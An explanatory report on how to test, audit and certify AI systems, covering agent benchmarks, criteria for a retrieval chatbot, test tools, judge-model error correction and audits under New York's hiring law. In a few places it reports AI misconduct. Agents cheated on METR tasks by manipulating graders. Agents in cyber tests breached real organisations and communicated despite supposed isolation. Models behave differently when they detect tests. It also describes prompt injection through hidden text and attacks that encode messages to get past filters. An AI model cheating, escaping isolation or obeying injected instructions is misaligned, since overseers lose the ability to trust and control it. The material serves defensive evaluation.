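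Testing gets harder still with an *agent*, a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can use tools, see the results and choose its next step. An agent that files building applications could delete someone else's application by mistake, then file the new one and correctly report that it has done so. The tester therefore has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, a program checks after each conversation whether the shop's database is in the state it should be in. The test also measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in fewer than half of single attempts, and completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks eight times out of eight. Newer models do much better, but an office that handles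 the same request every day should still measure success over repeated attempts.

### Testing the model or the finished application

As with the pedestrian detector, testing the model alone can give misleading results. A chatbot with an excellent model will still give wrong answers if the search program supplies an outdated regulation. A model that sometimes writes insults may be acceptable behind a filter that reliably blocks them.

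*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives two reasons for testing the finished application. The first, also found in the assessment catalogues, is that the tolerable error depends on the use. The second is that an application connects the model to other data and software, each of which can fail. The British Standards Institution's scheme for language model applications also covers the whole application.

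Checking the intermediate steps makes failures easier to repair. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, 14 because the search program didn't find the right passage and six because the model misread it. Replacing the model could then fix at most six errors, but a tester who saw only the answers might well have recommended a better model.

Model tests are still useful for choosing a supplier and for assessing dangers that come with any use of the model, such as knowledge of weapons. But they should narrow down the application tests, not replace them.

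### Criteria for a retrieval chatbot

The building office could start with these five criteria. The limits are invented, and the office would have to justify them from its own risk assessment:

| Risk | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers | At most 2% of answers contain an error that could mislead a resident about a permit | Officials grade the answers to 500 randomly chosen questions |
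| Answers without support in the source | At least 98% of statements follow from the retrieved passages | A grader compares each statement with the passages |
| Harmful output | No dangerous building advice | Testers send 1,000 prompts written to provoke it |
| Injected instructions | No instruction hidden in a document takes effect | Testers plant instructions in documents and vary them |
| Data leakage | No user receives personal data that they have no right to see | Testers add invented personal records and try to obtain them |

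The chatbot can get at most four of the 500 questions wrong if the test is to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%. If none of the 1,000 provoking prompts succeeds, the success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. Neither result covers a user who keeps rephrasing a request until one version works.

**Correctness and support** don't always go together. Suppose the town has just raised the limit for sheds from 30 to 40 cubic metres but has not updated the chatbot's documents. If the chatbot answers "30", the documents support the answer, but it is wrong. If it answers "40" because the new rule was in the model's training data, the answer is right but unsupported, and the office can't rely on that happening again. To test support, a grader splits each answer into single statements and marks those that the retrieved passages don't support.

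The tester should include some questions that the documents don't answer, to check whether the chatbot's replies state this. The tester also has to count needless refusals, because otherwise a chatbot that refers every resident to the office would meet all five criteria.

**Injected instructions** work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. *Risiken (generativer) KI*, a set of slides from the association of German counties (Deutscher Landkreistag), gives the example of an instruction hidden in a building application. An applicant could, for instance, write in white letters on a white page that the application meets every requirement and deserves approval. An official wouldn't see the sentence, but a model summarising the application would read it and might obey.

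The tester plants such sentences in otherwise normal documents and measures how often they change the result. Because an attacker can try again, a low attack success rate is less reassuring than an equally low error rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Stronger attacks have also broken many defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against injected instructions and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. It is therefore safer to limit what a deceived model can do. For example, if only an official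 can approve an application, a hidden instruction may bias the model's summary but can't make the model grant a permit.

**Data leakage** is easier to test. The tester can add a record for an invented resident with a unique file number, then ask for it in many ways from an account without access. A simple script can check all the answers for the number. The best safeguard is again outside the model, in a search program that returns only records the user may see, so that the model has no forbidden record to reveal.

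### BSI's catalogue for public administration

A German federal authority can base such a list on BSI's catalogue of criteria for generative AI in public administration, which usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025) describes. The catalogue covers a system from development to decommissioning and includes guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews.

The catalogue is not binding, and it does not specify methods, thresholds or test procedures. An authority following it would know to examine wrong answers, for example, but would have to choose the 2% limit and the 500 questions itself. Consultants at usd, a security firm that sells such audits, consider the criteria detailed enough for an audit but warn that applying them takes a lot of expertise. BSI points out that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act.

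This fits BSI's 2023 written statement to the German parliament, which recommended combining general security standards for all AI applications with specific ones for each industry and use. But it is unclear how much influence the catalogue has. In 2026, members of parliament asked whether the ministries shared a catalogue of criteria for using AI. In its answer, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), the government referred to existing laws and to general guidelines that the ministries had agreed on, but did not mention BSI's catalogue.

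### What 17 organisations learned in Singapore

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation started a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The applications included an airport assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, a tool that summarises medical reports and one that helps investigate money laundering, according to the foundation's brochure *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025). Twelve of the applications were for internal use, and 12 kept a person involved in the process.

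The rules were strict enough to make the results relevant. According to AI Verify Foundation, each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just check whether the organisation followed its own processes.

Deciding what to test turned out to be difficult. Most organisations wanted to test for accuracy, robustness, compliance with industry-specific rules, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. No organisation had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic questions and attacks, often with AI. They mostly relied on human reviewers and judge models to grade the answers.

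The AI Verify Foundation recommends testing what matters for the particular use, expecting to create new test data, examining the steps inside the application, and using judge models with caution. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

These findings support the view that criteria have to fit the application, but they are weaker evidence about which tests work. The organisations volunteered, and each had its own application and tester, so nobody could compare how many faults different methods would have found in the same chatbot.

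IMDA has since drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covers invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attacks. These risks are much the same as the five on the building office's list.

### Five tools and what they miss

Testers can automate part of this work with free software. Five well-known tools and benchmarks do rather different jobs:

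| Tool | What it tests | How it scores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Whatever the tester defines, including agents with tools | Exact comparison, a program, a judge model or a person | Anything the tester didn't define |
| Project Moonshot | Models and applications, with benchmarks and attacks | A metric for each benchmark, which can become a grade | Risks specific to one use, unless the tester adds data |
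| garak | Known weaknesses, such as jailbreaks and leaked data | The share of responses in which a detector finds no failure | New attacks, and failures that the detectors don't recognise |
| PyRIT | Resistance to attacks, including long conversations | Rules or a judge model decide whether an attack succeeded | Ordinary errors, and attacks nobody set up |
| AILuminate | Harmful responses in twelve categories | A grade relative to reference models | Factual errors, tools and long conversations |

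A test in Inspect, which AISI built, consists of a data set, a *solver*, which produces the answers, and a *scorer*, which grades them. The building office could load its 500 questions, connect the chatbot as the solver and run each question through it several times. Inspect can also run an agent in a closed-off environment and record every step. It comes with many ready-made tests, but the office would have to write its own tests about sheds.

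Project Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, is easier for beginners because it bundles data sets and metrics into ready-made tests. The foundation plans to add the starter kit and the lessons from its pilot.

NVIDIA's garak works like a security scanner. A *probe* sends prompts of a known type, such as requests in an unusual encoding, and a *detector* checks the answers for signs that the prompts worked. Some detectors only search for certain words, so they may count a harmless answer as a failure or miss a harmful one in unexpected wording. Someone should therefore read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers.

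Microsoft's PyRIT can use one language model to attack another. The tester sets a goal, such as getting another resident's file number, and the attacking model adapts each message to the chatbot's last reply. It can also translate or encode its messages to get past filters. This imitates a determined attacker more closely than a fixed list of prompts does, but two testers using different attacking models can get very different results.

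The results of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, are the easiest to compare. The benchmark covers hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and hate, and MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret. Judge models determine what share of a system's responses break the benchmark's rules. A system is rated "Good" if its share is 0.5 to 1.5 times that of the reference models. If the reference models fail on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 2.5% is still "Good". This rating may help a buyer compare two models, but it doesn't show that a 2.5% failure rate is acceptable for the building office.

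### Judge models and their errors

Grading 500 answers takes an official several days, and the office would have to repeat this after every update. So testers often use a judge model to grade each answer as pass or fail, given the question and a list of rules.

Judge models can be good, but they have biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. The paper also found that judges can favour longer answers and may favour their own. Current judges are better, but a tester still has to check for these problems on the answers being judged.

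For this, officials grade some of the same answers, and the tester compares their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly rejects 5% of good answers. It then rejects 8% of the chatbot's answers. If *t* is the true failure rate, the rejected answers consist of 90% of the failures and 5% of the rest:

0.08 = 0.90*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

*t* = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5%

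Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are failures. The judge catches 32 of them but also rejects 48 good answers, so most of its rejections are wrong. An office that treated the judge's 8% rejection rate as the failure rate would get an estimate more than twice the true rate.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. Suppose the 5% false alarm rate comes from the judge rejecting ten of 200 good answers. The true rate could plausibly be between 2.4% and 9%. At 2.4%, the chatbot's failure rate would be 6.4%. At 9%, we would expect the judge to reject more than 8% of the answers even if the chatbot never failed, so the data would not rule out a perfect chatbot. With 100 false alarms in 2,000 good answers, the range for the chatbot's failure rate shrinks to about 2.3% to 4.5%, leaving aside the other uncertainties.

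The judge's error rates can also change with the system under test. A judge that misses most wrong numbers may work well on a chatbot that invents whole regulations but badly on a newer version that only gets fees slightly wrong, so each new version needs a fresh sample of human grades. A simple program is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes when it can do the grading, as with the invented file number.

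### How scoring rules decide the result

Even with a perfect judge, someone has to decide what counts as success. An agent that completes a task in 30% of attempts will pass 83% of the time if it needs one success in five attempts, but 0.2% of the time if it needs five. Requiring one success may suit a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep the one that works, while requiring five suits an agent that files applications without supervision.

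METR ran into a more awkward version of this problem in June 2026. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated, for example by finding the expected answer or manipulating the program that grades it. Counting these attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures.

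A model that cheats has not done the task, so counting the run as a success would overstate its usefulness. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its capability. METR did not consider the figures robust, and its tasks are too short to measure such long horizons reliably. A tester should decide how to score cheating before the test and report how the result would change under another rule.

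The grading program can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, after developers had used the benchmark to compare models for well over a year, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every correct solution and all the other tests were sound, a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores.

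### The test environment needs a criterion too

An agent can do damage during a test, unlike a pedestrian detector processing stored images, because it has tools and may use them in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. According to METR's report on the OpenAI case, the agents also exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files even though they were supposed to be isolated.

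Isolation should therefore be a separate criterion that the test environment must meet before anyone tests the agent. It could state that no agent can reach a computer, an account or another agent that the tester has not approved. Before each run, the tester tries to get out of the environment by every known route, including less obvious ones such as software downloads and internet address lookups. A monitor outside the agent's reach watches the traffic and stops the run at the first unapproved connection. The environment should contain only invented passwords and data, so an escape does less harm.

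A capable agent may find a route that the tester has missed. This is a good reason to keep connections few, even if some tests become less realistic.

### Capability thresholds

Most criteria state what a system must do well. For the most capable models, developers also use *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities so dangerous that a model may have them only with special safeguards. If a tester forgets to give a model the tools it needs, the model fails the tasks, which would normally count against it but here makes it appear safe.

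Testing with too few attempts can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. As with attack tests, a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, so testers should try hard to bring it out.

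OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of cyberattack capability. At the High level, a model removes obstacles that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At the Critical level, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model to do so. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

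Anthropic uses thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

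Both companies have to decide what words like "significantly" mean. They can't test directly whether a model helps someone build a weapon, so they rely on substitutes, such as exam questions, expert opinion and exercises in which people plan part of the work with and without the model. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has met a threshold. Applying these thresholds is therefore closer to judging a safety case than to checking a 2% error limit, and the developer makes that judgment about its own model.

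The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies to providers of models with *systemic risk*. The AI Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This limit is easy to check but is a weak indicator of what a model can do. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* that these providers must write a safety framework, evaluate the model before release, submit a report on it and report serious incidents. The framework must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, but each provider chooses its own tiers. Following the code is voluntary, though the duties behind it come from the AI Act.

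Christoph's main criticism is that evaluation methods are developing faster than the standards that would make their results comparable. He wants every report to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to bring out its capabilities, which hazards they covered, and which statistical tests they used. A regulator in another country could then judge whether a result was good enough without repeating the work. These details would also help with capability thresholds, since a finding that a model can't do something means little without them.

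The code also requires providers to decide who is responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers would do well to give them to different people, because a manager who is eager to release a model has little reason to insist on a harder test.

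## Can the test tools and the assessors be relied on?

Suppose a bank tests its own credit model with free software and records that the model treats women and men alike. Some people think this is enough if the software is good, because the bank knows its model best and can cheaply repeat the test after every update. Others want an independent assessor to examine the model, its training data and the bank's internal records, because the bank gains most from a pass. Both approaches depend on reliable software, since an assessor needs it too.

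### What a test tool has to do

Germany's AI standardisation roadmap of December 2022 called for criteria for tools that test AI systems. Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues (2026), in *DIN SPEC 92006*, responded with nine requirements. For a tool that compares how a credit model treats women and men, these could mean:

- Fitness for purpose: the tool measures what the bank needs to know. Overall accuracy alone would not reveal a gap between groups.
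- Correctness: it calculates the refusal rates without mistakes.
- Protection against alteration and falsification: nobody can change a gap of 6.2 points to 2.6 in the stored report.
- Protection against loss: the report still exists when an assessor asks for it two years later.
- Authorised use: only people with permission can run the test or change its settings.
- Documentation: the manual gives the formulas and explains when they are unsuitable.
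- Traceability: an assessor can follow each figure back to the model version, data and settings.
- Reproducibility: a second run with the same inputs gives the same result.
- Reliability: the tool doesn't fail or silently skip records when the data set is large.

According to DIN, the document does not cover tools that check a system's documentation or tools for testing AI systems that affect safety at work. Its 25 authors approved it themselves, whereas a full standard needs wider agreement. At least two of them, Eisl and Höhndorf, had earlier presented their own test toolbox, SafeAI-Kit. People who build tools know what can go wrong with them, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet.

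DIN (2026) also provides a standard *tool card* with 13 fields, so that users can compare tools. A shortened card for Fairlearn, the free fairness library, could look like this:

| Field | Fairlearn |
|---|---|
| Test item | The predictions of a trained model |
| Test input data | True outcomes, predictions and each person's group |
| Output | A metric for each group, and the differences or ratios between groups |
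| Trustworthiness dimension | Fairness |
| Task applicability | Classification and numerical predictions |
| Model access | Predictions only |
| Automatability | A script can repeat the test after every update |
| Lifecycle stage | Development and operation |
| Accessibility | Free and open source |

A company can see from the card that Fairlearn needs a record of applicants' groups and the model's predictions, but not access to the model itself, which a supplier may keep secret. But a developer can fill in every field of the card for a tool that calculates wrongly, so somebody also has to test the tool.

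### Planting known faults

The simplest check is to run the tool on data for which the tester already knows the answer. For example, a correct tool must report the 6.2-point gap between women and men in the bank's 10,000 past loans.

This doesn't work for a tool that searches for unknown faults, because nobody knows how many there are. The tester can plant some instead. Suppose a tool looks for loan records with the wrong outcome. The tester copies the data, deliberately changes 50 outcomes and runs the tool, which flags 60 records:

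- 40 are planted errors.
- 12 are genuine errors that nobody had noticed.
- 8 are correct records, so they are false alarms.

The tool found 80% of the planted errors. If it finds genuine errors equally well, the 12 it found suggest that the data originally contained about 12 / 0.8 = 15, so about three remain. With only 50 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 66% and 90%.

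Planted errors may also be easier to find than genuine ones. A randomly changed record might show a default by someone who never missed a payment, an obvious inconsistency, whereas a branch that misread the rules might make the same plausible mistake in hundreds of loan records. If the 12 genuine errors the tool found were only half of the total, it missed another 12. Testers should therefore copy faults that have occurred in real systems, and someone other than the tool's developer should choose them.

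Results like these are useful to buyers even when they are unflattering. For example, Domino's developers reported that it missed most of the known weak slices in their tests.

### Catalogues and unsuitable methods

A company looking for tools might start with the OECD's public catalogue, but a listing is not evidence that a tool works. The OECD states that the entries "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

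In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed guidance, questionnaires and software that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. More than 38% of them mentioned, recommended or contained at least one of three measures that researchers had shown to be problematic when used to assess AI systems. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the number of tools reviewed at 18, so the figure corresponds to seven. At least 12 entries in the OECD's catalogue had the same problem.

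The review shows that official publication doesn't guarantee a tool's quality. It doesn't show that 38% of tools give wrong results, because the sample is small and the count includes tools that only mention a measure. Kaye and Dixon's case studies concern fairness and explainability, where a program can calculate correctly and still give misleading results. For example, Aequitas applies the four-fifths rule to error rates.

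Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog, challenges a key assumption behind explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* warns that developers can make a biased model look fair in the output of such tools. Better software can't prevent this, because the developer who runs the test also controls the model. This is a good reason to involve an outside assessor, provided that the verdict doesn't depend mostly on which assessor the developer hired.

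### How often two assessors agree

Two assessors each examine the same 100 items in a catalogue, and each passes 80 of them:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **First assessor fails** | 10 | 10 |

The two assessors agree on 80 items, but chance could explain much of this agreement. Two people who each passed 80% of items at random would agree on 68% of them, because both would pass an item 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

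*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the assessors achieved. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

In the table, when one assessor marks an item as failed, the other does so only half the time. This is worrying because a developer who gets a bad result could try another assessor.

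Kappa depends on how many items pass, so a certifier should also publish the full table. For grades from A to D, as in the MISSION KI standard, weighted kappa can count a disagreement between A and D as worse than one between A and B. Two assessors with the same training may overlook the same fault, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A certifier can check for this by giving assessors files with planted faults, as it would for a tool.

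### Pilots and interviews

Accreditation bodies, which check whether certifiers are competent and impartial, want assessments to be comparable and reproducible. In the proceedings edited by Görge and colleagues, Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS argue that the general procedures for certifying AI already exist. They find that AI certification lacks standard ways to measure properties such as bias and robustness, thresholds for those properties, and tests that give the same result in different laboratories. They also suggest developing reference data sets, which a laboratory could use much as it uses a known weight to check its scales.

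Until these exist, Kuch and Kirmes would assess complex models indirectly. They call certification of an organisation's AI management system "the only trust anchor available" for such models. That seems too pessimistic for systems whose errors a tester can count, such as the bank's credit model.

Fresz, Brajovic and Huber reached a similar conclusion from two German studies that they summarise in the same volume. They expect certification to rely mainly on how developers build their systems. In one study, 15 interviews with experts on explanation methods and certification suggested that explanations can reveal a bias but can't establish whether a model is safe to use. In the other, companies asked for specific tools and clear performance thresholds. Many already used the Fraunhofer catalogue but found it too long. These are opinions about what certification can achieve, so they don't show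 whether certified systems are safer.

In Switzerland, Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues analysed 38 standards, laws and guidelines, then developed a scheme with the certification company CertX and applied it to real systems. The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 ways of showing that a developer has met them. One objective is to define suitable performance metrics. To meet it, the developer has to justify the choice of metrics and state the expected results.

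The scheme combines this paperwork with automatic tests. When a developer changes the model's code or data, software retrains the model, repeats the tests and stores the results. A certifier can use the same software for independent tests. The team considered 95 technical methods and selected 50 for practical trials, partly based on how much computing power they needed. They found that developers of test toolboxes had worked largely apart from regulators, so it was unclear how suitable the toolboxes were for checking compliance.

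They tried the scheme on a program that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They report that the workflow could handle both, but give neither system's results nor the number of faults found, so it is unclear whether the scheme can distinguish a good system from a bad one. The scheme also doesn't yet cover fairness, data governance or privacy, so it could certify much of the bank's credit model without addressing the model's main risk.

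### What happened in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain software that employers use to screen job candidates or choose people for promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

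For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices telling applicants about hiring software. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have obeyed the law, because it applies only if the software largely determines the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers can therefore use the same program but have different duties. The paper uses "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

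Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. This is consistent with the earlier study's finding that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%.

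Missing data made the ratios hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose software selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.6. If it selected all 50 instead, it selected 95 of 150 women, or 63%, and the ratio is 1.27. The published 0.9 could be far too high or too low.

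Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data. If these applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they were distributed across groups like the other applicants, the share falls to 28%.

Some audits contained little information about the software in use. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little real data. At least one auditor used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, which does not test the hiring software. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

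DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

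If each problem was in a different company's audit, and both reviews found the one problem the city found, the reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 audits and kappa is only about 0.06. This is a rough illustration, because an audit may have had several problems, but even an independent reviewer is of little use if they almost never find a fault.

The New York results show that an independent auditor needs good data, a clear task and someone who checks the work. They are not evidence that companies should assess themselves. Many of the auditors also couldn't see how the software worked. Employers usually rent it, and according to *Null Compliance*, neither employers nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data and internal functions.

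### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor with *black-box access* can only send inputs to a system and read its answers. This is enough to measure error rates on ordinary cases. For other questions, an assessor needs to see more:

| Access | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| The system's answers | Error rates, differences between groups, attacks that need only answers |
| The model's internal calculations | Stronger attacks and, for some models, mathematical proofs |
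| Training data, logs and development records | Leaked test cases, poisoned data, unreported incidents |

Random inputs seldom trigger a very rare failure, but an assessor with access to the model's calculations can search for one. With access to the training data, the assessor may also find out why the model behaves this way. An assessor who sees only the model's answers also can't tell whether customers get the same version. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make similar arguments in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

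Developers can reply that deep access puts their business at risk. A competitor who obtains a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training, and an assessor may work for several competitors. Access to the training data could also expose any personal records it contains. For the most capable models, secrecy also protects the public, because criminals could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. Even with deep access, an assessor may reach the wrong verdict, since nobody can predict everything a large model will do by inspecting its weights.

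These are good reasons to control access rather than refuse it. Under the AI Act, notified bodies can already ask for training and test data. An assessor can work on the developer's premises and computers, or send in a test program and take away only the results. The developer can remove names from records before the assessor sees them. But an assessor who works entirely on the developer's computers has to trust that they contain the right model and complete logs. Confidentiality agreements can also keep the evidence from readers, as OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research may do.

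The access an assessor is given should depend on the claim being checked. To check whether the bank's model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, an assessor needs its predictions and reliable loan records, but probably not its source code. A claim that a model has no hidden backdoor is much harder to support, even with full access.

### Who pays the assessor

Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the audit's outcome. Yet the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for another contract next year. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor marked tools as "passed" on various checks, and they found no published audit in which it had marked a tool as failed. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because employers with bad results may have kept their audits private.

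Employers have a financial reason not to publish a low impact ratio, because it might give applicants evidence for a discrimination case. According to *Null Compliance*, fines for breaking the law could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

An experiment with pollution audits suggests that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants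 reduced their pollution.

AI assessments are harder to repeat than pollution measurements, so the effect may be smaller. The idea still seems worth trying for high-risk systems. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign the assessors and have a second team repeat some of their work.

### The cost for small firms

An outside assessment costs a small firm a larger share of its sales. A €50,000 assessment costs 0.005% of annual sales for a company that sells €1 billion, but 10% for a start-up that sells €500,000. A start-up that updates its product every month can't afford a new assessment each time. This cost is the best argument for self-assessment, and it explains why outside validation is optional under MISSION KI.

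Firms can share some of the cost. A vendor could pay for one thorough assessment of its hiring software, including the training data, and give the results to all its customers. International recognition of accredited assessors would also save the vendor from paying for the same tests in several countries, as Kuch and Kirmes point out. But sharing has limits, as New York's pooled audits show. Employers use the software on different applicants and may set different scores for rejection, so each would still need a smaller test with its own data.

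For systems that can do less harm, a regulator could accept self-assessments and have outsiders repeat a random sample. If one in ten self-assessments contains a serious error, outsiders who repeat 50 of them would find at least one such error about 99.5% of the time, assuming they recognise the errors. The regulator would then know roughly how common serious errors are, but not which of the unchecked firms made them, so this approach suits a product recommender better than a system that refuses people loans.
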